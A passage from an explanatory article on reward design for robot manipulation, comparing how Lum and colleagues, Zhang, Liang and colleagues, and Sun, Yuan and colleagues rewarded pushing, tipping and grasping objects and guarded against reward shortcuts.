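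The robot learned tasks such as pouring from a pitcher and putting a plate in a dish rack, and the policies worked on a physical robot without further training. Lum and colleagues report that their method outperformed replaying the demonstrated movement by 55% and imitation learning by 68%. Both alternatives copy movements, so these results show the benefit of letting the robot find its own, but not whether a robot rewarded only for the final position would have taken a shortcut.

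A video also limits the robot to what the person happened to do. If the person lifted a cup high over the table, the robot still gets more reward for lifting it high, even if the table is now empty. If the person slid the cup, the reward favours sliding.

### Pushes worth keeping

Pushing is sometimes the right method. In one demonstration that Lum and colleagues used, a person tips a box up against a wall, and the same reward formula worked for this task. A general penalty on pushing would have made the task harder to learn.

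Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Pushing and Grasping Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, trained a robot to push wide, flat objects to the edge of a table and grasp the part that hangs over. The robot earned 1 point for bringing the object to a suitable position near the edge, lost 1 for pushing it too far, and earned 5 for a successful grasp. They also fixed the order of events, so a push can't replace the grasp. The robot pushes for 144 steps, moves to a planned starting position for the grasp, adjusts its position for 84 steps, and then closes the gripper and lifts.

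The remedies above would each affect this push differently. A penalty for arriving without a grasp wouldn't apply, since the robot grasps the object before delivering it. ManiSkill's grasp condition neither rewards nor penalizes the push, so the robot would have to discover by chance that pushing first makes a grasp possible. A penalty on contact between the object and the table would apply at every step of the push, and could teach the robot to leave flat objects where they are.

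In *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020) divided the work between two arms. One pushed a box against a support and tipped it up, and the other grasped it. The first arm's reward increased with the box's tilt and decreased with the arm's distance from the box. The researchers regularly checked that each reward term was working correctly, to prevent the arm from exploiting it, and ended any attempt in which the box tilted beyond about 45 degrees. The first arm had a ball in place of a gripper, so it could never have earned a reward that required it to grasp the box.
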